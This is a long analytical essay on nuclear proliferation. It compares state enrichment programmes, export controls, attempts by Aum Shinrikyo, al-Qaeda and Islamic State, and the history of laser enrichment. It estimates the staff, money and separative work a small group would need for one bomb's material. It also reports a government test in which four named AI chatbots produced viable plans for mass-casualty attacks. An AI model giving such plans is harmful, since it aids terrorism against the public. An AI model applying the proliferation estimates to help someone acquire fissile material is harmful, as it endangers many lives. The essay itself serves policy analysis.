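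Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen some of the equipment in the Dubai storeroom and received it. Iran therefore started with goods from the same supplier, some of them from the same stock, and went on to run about 20,000 centrifuges. Iran had more engineers, more industry and a more capable state, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause, but access to the technology clearly does not explain the difference.

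### Organisation as an explanation

In *A theory of nuclear weapons project efficiency and inefficiency*, a chapter of the same book, Hymans (2012) attributes the slow projects mainly to management. He argues that projects tend to go well when their scientific and technical workers are well motivated, and that leaders keep them motivated by respecting their professional judgement. Reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, summarise his argument as saying that "legal-rational" states, which run on rules and professional institutions, can cope with a meddling leader, while "neo-patrimonial" states, which run on personal loyalty to the ruler, cannot.

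Braut-Hegghammer reaches a similar view from the archives of two such states, Iraq and Libya. *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, a summary of that work from Stanford's CISAC, says that Saddam fragmented his state while Muammar Gaddafi dismantled his. Both leaders lost some of their ability to oversee a complicated project, and Gaddafi lost more than Saddam.

The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study by the American company Union Carbide of how long countries would need to build a bomb using centrifuges. The study estimated about 5 years for highly industrial countries, 6.5 for intermediate ones and 8 for non-industrial ones. Non-industrial countries would also need help from an industrial country and would struggle to keep the plant secret. Libya had foreign help and about twenty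 years, but did not build a bomb.

Hymans dismisses two other explanations for the slow projects fairly convincingly. Lack of nuclear experience cannot explain the pattern, because most of the later states had already run a research reactor, while the first three nuclear powers had started from almost nothing. The choice between plutonium and HEU cannot explain it either, because neither route was clearly easier. Of the nine states that followed the United States, six first succeeded with plutonium and three with HEU, and those three included China and Pakistan, two of the poorest. A lack of commitment is harder to rule out. According to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, Braut-Hegghammer argues that both projects failed mainly because neither leader made the bomb the top priority. Seventeen cases are also too few to separate the effects of poor management from those of embargoes, air raids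 and wars, which mostly affected the later projects.

### Which delays better advice would have shortened

Iraq's centrifuge work is the best example of technical advice making a difference. According to Physics Today, the covert programme began in the summer of 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers helped. Iraq then built a modified version of an old design from Urenco, the European enrichment company. A good AI model might have saved some of that lost time, though a visiting engineer can also look at a faulty part and show someone how to make it properly. Better advice in 1982 might have saved more time by persuading Iraq to concentrate on fewer methods. It would not have prevented the bombing of Osiraq, the scientists' fear of giving Saddam bad news, or the invasion of Kuwait. Nor would it have saved a second reactor project, which, according to the IAEA, Iraq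 dropped in 1988 because electromagnetic separation had priority for resources.

Libya had an expert available for about a decade and still had no working centrifuge. Advice might have shortened the three years between the delivery of assembled machines and the first successful test, because that delay looks like a struggle with unfamiliar equipment. It might also have warned Libya much earlier that the plan lacked an adequate source of uranium gas. But more knowledge would not have solved the problems of the embargo, the missing rotating parts and the absent staff.

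Pakistan began with much of what an adviser could offer. Khan had worked for Urenco in the Netherlands and brought home copies of its centrifuge designs and useful contacts in Europe. Advice might have helped Iran most in moving from its first centrifuges to the far more productive later ones, but some of Iran's delay was political, including the limits in the 2015 agreement. North Korea's 2006 test failed because of a problem with the weapon, not the supply of fissile material.

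So advice would probably have saved months or a few years in some of these programmes, and perhaps very little time in Libya. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, David Allison and Stephen Herzog (2025) expect a larger effect, arguing that AI may make tacit knowledge less of a barrier by guiding less experienced people through practical steps. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery doubts that states with weak institutions would manage to absorb the new technology. Allison and Herzog reply that earlier nuclear technologies were specialised hardware, whereas AI is a general commercial product, so a state will already have people who use it well.

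Libya's scientists could surely have learned to use an AI model, but staff who did not come to work, or who hid their failures from the ruler, would still have had the same reasons to do so.

### Export controls

Governments responded to these programmes by restricting trade. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporting countries formed after India's nuclear test in 1974, keeps two lists of goods that its members agree to control. The first covers items made specially for nuclear use. The second, added in 1992 after inspectors had seen what Iraq bought, covers dual-use equipment, which also has ordinary industrial uses. Each government enforces the lists, which are not a treaty, through its own export licences.

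The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, a few months after Libya's disclosures. It binds every UN member, including those outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each must prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear weapons, control exports, and protect related materials within its territory. The resolution defines a non-state actor as anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, so it covers black-market networks like Khan's as well as terrorists.

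The Libyan case gives evidence both for and against trade restrictions. Most of the thirteen countries whose firms and workshops supplied Libya's order for 10,000 centrifuges already belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the parts still got through. However, the UN embargo blocked Libya's 1991 deal with the supply network, and Libya did not return to the network for three years.

Controls on goods also do little to stop information from spreading. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and pass on.

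### Kemp's case that controls cannot stop centrifuges

R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) reads the same history very differently. It argues that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that export controls could block. In the 1950s the necessary tools were the best that industry had. Ordinary manufacturing has since moved well past them, while the centrifuge needed for a weapon has stayed the same.

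Kemp argues that governments cannot keep centrifuge technology from states that want weapons. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that by Kemp's count thirteen of the twenty built enrichment facilities without outside help. Kemp told MIT News, in *3 Questions*, that the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. On this view, governments should pay more attention to why states want weapons.

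Kemp's estimate of the minimum effort is that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that makes enough HEU for one bomb a year, and that in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). Iraq spent at least a hundred times as much on Tarmiya, which was planned to produce about the same amount.

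Kemp and Hymans disagree less than they seem to. Kemp counts countries that developed centrifuges, including Italy and Sweden, which never built a bomb, while Hymans counts the years from a political decision to a weapon. Both think the technology has become easier but organisation is still hard. Kemp told MIT News that a state must know how to run a research and development programme, and he named Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their institutions.

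Kemp's case is weaker where it generalises from those twenty countries to "nearly all states". Countries that developed centrifuges are not a random sample, and Italy and Sweden had strong engineering industries. The $20 million is also an estimate rather than the recorded cost of a finished plant, and it is unlikely to cover years of failed attempts by beginners.

In Jenkins's summary of Kemp's argument, controls still force a state to develop the technology itself and to spend time finding and fixing faults, and they can keep it from building high-performance machines. If controls work mainly by making people solve problems on their own, an AI model that is good at diagnosing faults would reduce the delay that controls cause.

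### Whether the argument extends to a group without a state

Kemp's estimate of $20 million and a few dozen technicians was for states, but a rich armed group could find both, so the question is whether the estimate would also apply to such a group.

Few writers on nuclear terrorism have suggested that terrorists could produce their own fissile material, but Hymans points to a passage in Graham Allison's *Nuclear Terrorism* that does. It cites the novelist Tom Clancy, who thought that a sufficiently wealthy person could build a thermonuclear weapon in five to ten years. Hymans finds this hard to take seriously, and notes that elsewhere the book says terrorists have an easier task than states because they do not need to make their own material.

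A better argument for the possibility comes from research on how state programmes were organised. Rival agencies hampered Saddam's programme, and staff who did not care hampered Gaddafi's. A small group of committed people would have neither problem, and if motivation matters as much as Hymans thinks, it might use its time better than Iraq's 7,000 scientists did.

But Kemp's estimate leaves out much of what a state supplies without counting it as part of the project. Libya could import thousands of tonnes of uranium because it was a government. Iraq could send people abroad to study. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the apparent head of its programme, had trained at Manchester and Imperial College. Iraq could also put its plant inside a military zone and keep foreigners out. Most importantly, states could fail and try again. Iraq lost a reactor worth $750 million and started again with a different technology,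 and Libya made three separate attempts at centrifuges over two decades. A group with no territory or legal protection would have to succeed with whatever site, equipment and people it had, and it could lose all three in one police raid.

Most of the state programmes were also larger than a single bomb would require, because the governments wanted more than one weapon. Iraq was building two copies of its main complex. Even if Libya's 10,000 centrifuges had been as poor as Iran's first ones, they could have made about one and a half significant quantities a year. A group that wanted one bomb and was willing to wait several years for it could manage with far fewer machines. It would still have to get the first one running, which took Libya three years even with centrifuges that arrived assembled.

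## What armed groups without a state have tried

No armed group is publicly known to have got a centrifuge running. Three groups, Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and Islamic State, had enough money, people or territory to be worth comparing with states. All three showed some interest in nuclear weapons, but only Aum took any steps towards making its own fissile material, and it gave up while still looking for uranium ore.

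### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult whose leader, Shoko Asahara, preached that nuclear war would bring about Armageddon and that only his followers would survive. In March 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a statement by US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations staff who investigated the cult after the attack, cites a Japanese government estimate that the cult owned about $1 billion in assets. The cult's "Ministry of Science and Technology" reportedly had more than 300 members.

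Aum had about fifty times the money and several times the people that Kemp estimated a state would need at minimum. Japanese press reports said the cult had paid foreign companies over $400 million in three years, mostly for computers and parts, so not all of its wealth was in land and buildings.

Aum Shinrikyo's scientists were less impressive than their number suggests. RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005), a study for the US Air Force, says the cult had more than 300 scientists. That figure is probably too high, since the Senate staff gave a similar one for the whole ministry and said only that it included some skilled scientists. RAND lists degrees in medicine, biochemistry, biology and genetic engineering, finds nobody who was clearly a nuclear physicist, and calls many of the scientists second-rate. The cult did have physicists, including Hideo Murai, the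 head of the ministry, who had worked in research at Kobe Steel.

The best evidence of what Aum could manufacture is its attempt to copy a Russian assault rifle, which is far easier to make than a centrifuge. According to the Senate staff, the cult began making parts in July 1994 with computer-controlled machine tools. It planned to make as many as 1,000 rifles, and police later said that more than 100 members had taken part. Police found some finished guns and many parts the following spring, but the staff judged the cult's conventional arms programme basically unsuccessful.

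Aum tried hard to buy a nuclear bomb. Asahara led a delegation to Moscow in 1992 and met senior politicians. Kiyohide Hayakawa, who ran the cult's foreign operations, wrote "Nuclear warhead. How much?" in a notebook, along with a price of $15 million, though a US senator said it was unclear whether this reflected real negotiations. According to congressional investigators, the cult recruited at least two Russian nuclear scientists. But Russia's nuclear energy minister refused a meeting, and nobody sold the cult a weapon or any fissile material.

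The cult attempted production in Australia. Naruhito Noda, a former member of its science ministry, told VICE's *A Doomsday Cult Bought This Farm to Build Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the cult began discussing nuclear weapons in 1993 and immediately saw that Japan has hardly any uranium. So it bought a sheep farm at Banjawarn, in the remote interior of Western Australia, along with mineral exploration licences. Asahara brought 25 people there that year, and they talked to a geologist about how to ship ore to Japan. RAND says they found little uranium.

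Japan Today's *How close did the Aum cult come to getting a nuclear bomb?* (2025) reports that a former owner of the farm showed its reporter a hollow the cult had left, three metres across and one metre deep. A hole that size yields less than 20 tonnes of earth and rock. Uranium ore is usually less than 1% uranium, so even good ore would have given the cult under 200 kg of uranium, compared with the about six tonnes needed for one significant quantity. The hollow may not have been a mine, since a police officer told the same reporter that the cultists dug a large hole to hide evidence before they left.

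The evidence that Aum worked on enrichment is even weaker. *Sarin cult `doing nuclear research'* (Lloyd Parry, 1995) repeated a Japanese newspaper's report that police had taken a document on laser enrichment from a cult member during a traffic stop. *Cult Interested In Nuke Weapons*, a news agency report in the Spokesman-Review, said police suspected that Hayakawa had visited Australia to look into ways of purifying uranium, but the police would not confirm this. Cult members also broke into a laser laboratory at the electronics company NEC, but Hayakawa's notebooks show an interest in laser weapons, so the burglary may have had nothing to do with uranium. All of this is consistent with a few people having only read about enrichment.

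RAND gives several reasons why the cult gave up. Mining was extremely difficult, Australia refused to readmit key members, Asahara had prophesied that Armageddon would begin in 1995, and the chemical programme, which had produced sarin in 1993, was much further along. Hayakawa made eight trips to Russia in 1994, so the cult kept looking for advanced weapons to buy after it had stopped looking for ore.

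Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical work as engineering projects, blame fantastical thinking, limits imposed by its ideology, and capricious leadership. An article from NTI, a Washington group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, gives an example of the fantastical thinking: several members went to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for a machine that could cause earthquakes. According to the same article, the cult's buyers of military equipment had short attention spans and paid little attention to technical problems.

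Aum had about two years for its nuclear effort, from the first discussions to the subway attack. South Africa, the fastest of the later state programmes in Hymans's comparison, took five. The cult's failure is therefore weak evidence of what the same money and people could have done with ten years and a leader who stuck to one project.

Aum Shinrikyo's experience with other weapons is more informative about skill. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) examined the cult's difficulties in making chemical and biological agents in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). At the launch of the first edition, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that a trained chemist can follow a recipe for a chemical weapon, but growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Enrichment is probably more like growing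 bacteria, judging by Libya's trouble with centrifuges that arrived assembled.

The cult kept some interest in nuclear technology after the attack. In 2000 Japanese police found that members had collected data on nuclear facilities in several countries, including data on a device for processing plutonium. A spokesman for the group said it wanted to know how to respond to accidents. RAND's timeline of the cult also lists American companies that the cult set up to buy high-tech equipment, and suggests that the purchases point to a switch to plutonium. The study does not identify the equipment, so this is weak evidence at most.

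### Al-Qaeda

Al-Qaeda sought nuclear weapons for longer than Aum, but nearly all its recorded efforts involved buying material or finished weapons, recruiting experts, or designing a bomb. RAND says the group had possibly hundreds of millions of dollars, a network of front companies, and shelter from governments in Sudan and then Afghanistan.

Al-Qaeda's attempts to buy nuclear material went badly. In late 1993 an aide to Osama bin Laden agreed to a scheme to obtain enriched uranium, but the sellers offered low-grade reactor fuel. A former member later testified in an American court that the group had been willing to pay $1.5 million for uranium in Khartoum, but he did not know whether the deal went through. Swindlers also sold the group "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that does not exist.

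The reactor fuel was useless to al-Qaeda because the group had no means of enriching it further. A group with a small enrichment plant could have used it if there was enough.

Al-Qaeda also looked for experts. Bin Laden met Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had spent 38 years in Pakistan's civilian nuclear programme, and mentioned radioactive material that an Uzbek militant group had acquired. Mahmood reportedly replied that it could not be used to make a bomb. RAND doubts that Mahmood had the specialised knowledge to build one, but a 2016 report by Bunn and three colleagues says that bin Laden met two leading Pakistani weapons scientists. One analyst whom RAND cites thinks the Pakistanis may have given al-Qaeda a "road map" of key technologies and suppliers. This is the closest thing to a production plan in the public record, but searches of the group's Afghan sites after the 2001 invasion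 found little sign of progress.

The 2016 report takes the programme more seriously than RAND did in 2005, because it could draw on a special CIA team's findings. The team found a focused weapons programme that had tested conventional explosives in the Afghan desert and whose chief reported to bin Laden's deputy. Weeks after the September 2001 attacks, US intelligence agencies had judged a crude bomb to be "well within" al-Qaeda's abilities if it could get the material. The later evidence makes the group look more capable of building a weapon, but it adds nothing about enrichment or reprocessing. Al-Qaeda apparently expected to get fissile material from others, as its opponents also assumed.

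Al-Qaeda continued its nuclear effort after losing Afghanistan. In 2002 and 2003 it tried to buy three objects in Saudi Arabia that it believed were Russian nuclear weapons. The deaths and arrests of its leaders then weakened it badly. RAND offers several explanations for why the effort failed without choosing between them, including the lack of suitable experts and the difficulty of telling real sellers from police and fraudsters. A British defence official told RAND's researchers that al-Qaeda had too many projects running at once.

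### Islamic State

Islamic State came closest to having the resources of a government. In 2014 it seized large parts of Iraq and Syria, including Mosul and its university. Two years later, Bunn and colleagues wrote that it had more money, territory, people and ability to recruit experts than al-Qaeda had ever had. It had also shown that it could manage large projects over a long period, which most terrorist groups find very hard. Hymans thinks this ability usually decides whether a state gets the bomb.

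Even so, they found no public evidence of a significant nuclear effort. The most worrying sign was that operatives involved in the November 2015 Paris attacks had filmed several hours of video outside the home of a senior official at a Belgian nuclear research centre, which held a substantial amount of HEU. The operatives may have been planning a kidnapping to get the material, but investigators could not establish this. An article in the group's magazine also imagined buying a bomb from corrupt Pakistani officials, and the New York Times reported that the group had spent more than a year trying to buy red mercury. All of these signs point to theft or purchase.

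That assessment dates from March 2016, when Islamic State still held Mosul, so it can't rule out a later attempt. But the group had little time, because it held the city for only about three years and was under air attack for most of them. Its leaders would have had good reason to reject production if they had considered it carefully, though no public evidence shows that they ever considered it.

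### How much these cases can show

The record is consistent with production being beyond such groups' abilities, but also with it being merely slower and less certain than the alternatives. Aum chose sarin because it was easier and the group's leader had a deadline, a choice that would have made sense even if a patient group could have enriched uranium in ten years. None of the three groups tried enrichment and failed at it, so nobody knows which step would have stopped a determined group.

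*Nuclear Terrorism Threats and Responses*, a paper by Hansell from about 2008, reports that experts at the US Departments of Energy and Homeland Security did not believe terrorists could enrich uranium or breed plutonium. By then investigators had found no serious terrorist attempt even to build a nuclear device, so the experts can hardly have based this belief on watching groups fail. Hansell argues that even states have had trouble with enrichment, and that the technology was unlikely to come within reach of terrorists soon.

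Hansell also describes a Russian study that appears to disagree. The Kurchatov Institute, Russia's leading nuclear research centre, rated the proliferation risk from low-enriched uranium at 39 times that from highly enriched uranium. This makes sense only if whoever steals the uranium can enrich it, and Hansell thinks the institute was probably considering states. But the paper allows that a non-state group might be able to enrich the uranium with help from someone inside a state programme.

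Some attempts may also have gone unnoticed. When Aum's party landed at Perth in 1993, customs officers found a generator, digging machines and concentrated acid in its luggage, and the group paid a fine of A$4,800. Mick Palmer, a former federal police official who worked on the investigation, told a reporter that the police had not known then what Aum was. The purpose of the farm became clear only after the subway attack. If the cult had never attacked anyone, its search for uranium might still be unknown, and another group's brief, unsuccessful effort could easily have left no public trace.

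I would put more weight on the groups' own choices.

### Armed groups and AI

Al-Qaeda and Aum were both willing to spend heavily and break any law, and both put most of their nuclear effort into finding a seller. They must have thought production was the worse option, if they understood it well enough to compare the two. Their choices depended on what they knew, so AI could change the comparison for a later group, and armed groups have already started using AI.

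Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, in 2025 and early 2026 for *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*. They said the group had begun using AI years earlier, and Juelich reports that it now uses AI in combat and daily operations. If an insurgency in one of the poorer parts of Nigeria can adopt AI, lack of access is unlikely to hold other groups back.

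Juelich also describes a test that GAO reported on 18 November 2026. GAO investigators asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with terrorist attacks, and all four produced viable plans. The plans included mass-casualty bombings in American cities and strikes on the electrical grid. A few people can prepare such attacks in weeks or months without fissile material, so the test doesn't show that a chatbot can help anyone run an enrichment plant.

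Al-Qaeda and Islamic State could have learned from any current AI model that red mercury does not exist, which would have saved them money and perhaps sent them after real material. That would have made them more dangerous as thieves and buyers, but no closer to producing fissile material. Aum would have learned before it bought a sheep farm that it needed tonnes of uranium, an enrichment plant and probably many years. Because the cult expected Armageddon in 1995, it might just have turned to sarin sooner.

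## What the development of laser enrichment shows about compact plants

Laser enrichment, the subject of the document that Japanese police reportedly took from an Aum member, is the method analysts name most often when they worry about small, hidden plants. Governments and companies have worked on it for about fifty years, with far more skill than Aum had and often more money, but none has yet opened a commercial plant. Their record is useful but imperfect evidence of how hard it is to get a compact method working, because they wanted to sell cheap reactor fuel year after year, whereas an armed group would want one batch of HEU at almost any price.

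### How the method works

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 absorb slightly different colours of light, so a finely tuned laser gives energy mainly to the atoms or molecules that contain one isotope. These then behave differently from the rest, so other equipment can separate them.

A laser plant has to do the same separative work as a centrifuge plant, about 5,400 SWU for one significant quantity, but supporters hope that each stage will do much more of it. Wald, in *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?*, reports their claim that lasers need far fewer passes than centrifuges. *SILEX*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), more cautiously describes the gain from each pass of the leading process as modest and notes that few outsiders have been able to check the developer's efficiency claims.

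### The national programmes

At least 27 countries have worked on laser enrichment since the 1970s, according to a tally reproduced on the blog Law in Action. Most gave up, largely because they could make only tiny batches. The tally probably counts small university projects alongside national programmes, so it is better evidence of how widely the idea spread than of how many serious attempts failed.

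Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the US government's nuclear weapons laboratories, began work on laser enrichment in the early 1970s. A National Academies review from about 1991 put the cost by then at roughly $1.55 billion, including a version of the process for plutonium. The laboratory had enriched about 50 kg of uranium from 0.7% to 1.0% uranium-235. Assuming the usual 0.3% in the waste, this took about 13 separative work units (SWU), which one of Iran's first-generation centrifuges could do in 17 years. Livermore was developing equipment and had no reason to stockpile enriched uranium, so the total understates what its machines could have done. Still, it shows that a programme can become highly skilled and spend heavily before it produces much material.

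The programme ended in June 1999, when USEC, the company that had taken over the government's enrichment business the year before, voted to suspend it. Laser Focus World's *US Enrichment Corp. shuts down AVLIS* (1999) puts the total cost over 26 years at $1.9 billion and reports that about 500 people at the laboratory were still working on the project. USEC said recent test runs had revealed problems that would take at least another year to fix and would push the cost of a commercial plant above the previous estimate of $2.5 billion. It also said enrichment prices were too low to justify the risk, even if engineers solved the problems.

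Bruce Warner, who led the work at Livermore, admitted to "a bumpy road" but insisted that the method worked. Warner had a programme to defend, but USEC's spokeswoman also declined to say that the technology would fail. The American government's laser programme therefore probably ended because the process was too expensive for making commercial reactor fuel and, after a quarter of a century, still not reliable enough to build a plant around. The unreliability would matter to a terrorist group, but the commercial cost would not matter much.

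### SILEX and its changing owners

USEC turned to a rival process called SILEX, which two scientists at Silex Systems, a Sydney company, had invented in the 1990s. SILEX is now the most advanced laser method, and its development has continued after several backers withdrew.

USEC had dropped out by the time General Electric took up the technology in 2006. *The Evolution of Laser Enrichment and Formation of GLE*, published by Global Laser Enrichment (GLE), describes what followed. General Electric's nuclear business formed GLE in 2007 to commercialise the process. Cameco, a Canadian uranium producer, bought 24% of GLE the next year, and by 2010 GLE had a prototype, the Test Loop, in Wilmington, North Carolina. In September 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, approved a full-scale plant there.

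GLE never built the plant. Demand for fuel had fallen after the Fukushima accident of 2011, and the world had more enrichment capacity than it needed. In 2014 GLE, which had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, stopped its work in Sydney and mothballed a site in Tennessee. General Electric and its partner Hitachi agreed in 2019 to sell their 76% share to Silex and Cameco. The sale went through in 2021, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission terminated the unused licence in January of that year.

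The market then recovered, partly because Western buyers wanted to stop depending on Russia. In May 2025 GLE began a large-scale test at Wilmington, and by October an outside company had confirmed that the process had reached "technology readiness level 6", roughly a pilot-scale prototype that works under realistic conditions. Level 9 is a proven plant in normal operation. According to World Nuclear News' *GLE completes landmark laser technology demonstration* (2025), GLE planned to make hundreds of kilograms of low-enriched uranium by the end of that year.

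This is much more than Livermore had made by 1991. If GLE enriched the uranium to 5%, producing 300 kg would have taken about 2,200 SWU, or 40% of the work needed for one significant quantity. GLE did not publish the enrichment level or a final total in that announcement, so the figure is only a guide to scale. But it suggests that a laser prototype can now do enough separative work to matter for a weapon, which nobody could have said with confidence ten years earlier.

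The NRC licensed GLE's next plant, at Paducah in Kentucky, on 30 November 2026. The review took 16 months, half the usual time for an enrichment plant, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). The plant would first process the US government's old enrichment waste, which still contains some uranium-235, and could later make reactor fuel enriched to up to 8% uranium-235. The licence allows 6 million SWU a year, which is less than the 8 million investors had expected from Silex Systems' *Global Laser Enrichment* but nearly half of what American reactor operators bought in 2025.

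The plant is licensed but may not be built. Mercer (2026), in *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years*, puts its cost at $1.76 billion and the start of production at 2030, and notes that the owners have not made a final decision to invest. GLE still has to demonstrate the process with full-scale equipment. But Cameco agreed in September 2026 to buy everything the plant makes. The US government has mostly backed other companies. In January 2026 the Department of Energy gave GLE $28 million to develop its technology, and gave General Matter and Orano $900 million each to build enrichment capacity.

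If GLE keeps to its schedule, SILEX will have taken more than thirty years to get from invention to commercial production.

### Start-ups with a few dozen people

The recent start-ups are a closer comparison for an armed group because they are small. LIS Technologies, an American company founded in 2023, has between 25 and 50 employees and has raised over $71 million, according to Distill Intelligence's *Latest LIS Technologies News & Updates*. That is about as many staff as Kemp's minimum for a centrifuge programme, and more than three times as much money.

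*LIS Technologies raises $12M for laser uranium enrichment* (2024) says that researchers had already demonstrated the company's process in the 1980s and 1990s, and rates it at readiness level 4, meaning that the main parts have worked together in a laboratory. Jeffrey Eerkens, who developed the process, told journalists more than ten years ago that it was ready to scale up, and later co-founded the company. LIS Technologies (2026) announced in October that its test facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had received its first shipment of uranium. The company also plans a $1.38 billion plant nearby, which the State of Tennessee's *LIS Technologies to Invest More Than $1 Billion in Laser Uranium Enrichment* says will supply reactors and national defence.

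A team of about the right size, working legally and with an experienced inventor, took three years to obtain uranium. Some of that time went on raising money and satisfying regulators, which a group operating illegally would not do in the same way. But the group would also have to find usable uranium without a licence, which even the Libyan government never managed to do in quantity.

Two other young companies are starting with elements other than uranium. Quantum Leap Energy, which belongs to ASP Isotopes, is adapting a laser process that its parent developed for medical and semiconductor isotopes, according to ETF Trends. The reactor company TerraPower has signed an agreement with ASP Isotopes in the hope of getting fuel. Hexium has raised $12 million to revive the Livermore method, but Power Technology reports that it will start with lithium. Success with lithium or silicon would give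 these companies useful experience but would be weak evidence that they could enrich uranium.

| Developer | Started | Staff | Money | Furthest point reached with uranium | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore and USEC | 1973 | About 500 in 1999 | $1.9 billion | Test runs; cancelled in 1999 | Laser Focus World |
| Global Laser Enrichment | 2007 | – | $1.76 billion planned for its plant | Large-scale demonstration in 2025; licence in 2026 | World Nuclear News, Mercer |
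| LIS Technologies | 2023 | 25–50 | Over $71 million raised | First uranium delivered for testing in 2026 | Distill Intelligence, LIS Technologies |

### The dispute over proliferation

The physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen started the public argument with an article in Nature in 2010. They warned that enrichment was becoming so cheap and small that satellites would hardly be able to detect it, and urged the US Congress to discourage the technology. They weighed this risk against a small benefit. Cohen's university reported in UCI News' *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky* that laser enrichment would save an American household no more than about $2 a month. In a longer version of the argument, Slakey and Cohen cut this to 45 cents at most, using SILEX's forecast that it would win only a quarter of the market in 15 years. They write that General Electric and Hitachi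 did not dispute the figures, but told reporters that proliferation was not the NRC's business.

In November 2010 Slakey petitioned the NRC on behalf of the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists. The APS wanted the NRC to make every company applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant assess the proliferation risks, including whether someone could build such a plant without being noticed. Almost all of the 2,389 people and organisations that commented supported the petition, though most sent identical emails.

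In 2013 the NRC refused to require proliferation assessments from license applicants. Its *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013) argues mainly that a company could not write a useful assessment without access to intelligence. Other parts of the government, led by the State Department, already did this work, and had assessed SILEX in 1999 before letting it into the country. APS (2013) called the decision unfortunate and said the change would have immediately strengthened the barrier against proliferation.

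The NRC also rejected the claim that laser plants would be small. The proposed Wilmington plant needed nearly 100 acres and a main building of 600,000 square feet. It would use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant of equal capacity and be only a third to a half smaller. The NRC knew of no enrichment technology too small or too efficient to detect.

These numbers are good evidence about Wilmington, but they don't address the petition's concern. That plant was planned to produce 6 million SWU a year, enough for about 1,100 significant quantities. Someone who wanted only one would build a plant with about a thousandth of that capacity, and the NRC did not estimate how large such a plant would be.

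In a 2016 technical assessment of the newer laser methods, Ryan Snyder estimated that a plant making about 30 kg of 90% enriched uranium a year could be smaller than a basketball court. NTI's *The Double-Edged Sword of Laser Enrichment* uses this figure to argue that a plant could fit in an ordinary warehouse. Nobody has built such a plant, and the important details of the process are secret, so the estimate is better evidence of what physics allows than of what a builder would achieve.

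A laser plant's small size is also less alarming when compared with that of centrifuge plants. Making the same amount with Iran's best widely used centrifuges would take about 880 machines, which would cover two basketball courts at the spacing used at Natanz. Modern Western centrifuges might fit on one court. That difference would matter little to a group that could find either space, so floor space alone is a poor reason to treat lasers as a new kind of threat.

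The petition's last argument was that commercial success would itself attract imitators. The NRC replied only that it does not consider this when it decides on a licence. That may be legally correct, but it does not answer the argument. Most of the countries that tried laser enrichment gave up on it, and a working plant in Kentucky would show them that the problem can be solved. The 2025 demonstration has already partly shown this.

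More recent writers worry mainly about states. NTI thinks laser enrichment would lower the barrier for a determined country, but warns that a secret programme would still need highly specialised expertise and that many states would struggle to get the lasers. CSIS names Iran as the kind of country that could add lasers to an existing programme. It dismisses the terrorist threat in two sentences, calling the barriers "prohibitive" because terrorists could not handle the uranium gas or run complex laser systems. That is probably right today, but it rests on terrorists' lack of skill, and CSIS neither estimates how much skill the work takes nor considers whether AI could supply some of it. CSIS also complains that the debate relies on outdated studies of earlier laser experiments, and calls for a new public assessment.

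### Other compact methods

Developers have also promoted alternatives to centrifuges other than lasers. Around 1991, according to the National Academies, the Japanese company Asahi Chemical had a pilot plant using a chemical process that it considered competitive with centrifuges, and France had a different chemical process that it thought better than its existing diffusion plant. Neither led to a commercial plant. South Africa made HEU for its weapons with an aerodynamic method, which separates isotopes in fast-moving gas, but the method used a great deal of electricity and was not compact.

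A newer laser-based method is intended for medical isotopes. In APS's *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation*, its developer guessed that it was unlikely to compete with existing methods for enriching uranium. As with the cancelled American programme, this is a commercial judgement. It would be more reassuring with an estimate of how much uranium the method could enrich, competitively or not.

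### What held the developers back and what AI could shorten

Much of the commercial delay had nothing to do with science. GLE had a licence in 2012 but did not build because nobody needed the fuel. It then lost its largest owner, waited for a new buyer, and waited again for the market. It still needs investors and several years of construction. AI could do little to shorten these delays, but a terrorist group would not face most of them, since it would not need customers or a licence. SILEX's thirty years should therefore not be taken as the time the technology needs.

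Commercial failure also doesn't prove that a group couldn't produce a single batch, because a company has to meet a much stricter standard of success. A laser plant whose separative work cost a hundred times what the US government expected from its centrifuges in 1978 would bankrupt any company. At that price, the separative work for one significant quantity would cost a group about $46 million in 1978 dollars, which Aum could have paid. The group would also have to pay for building the plant.

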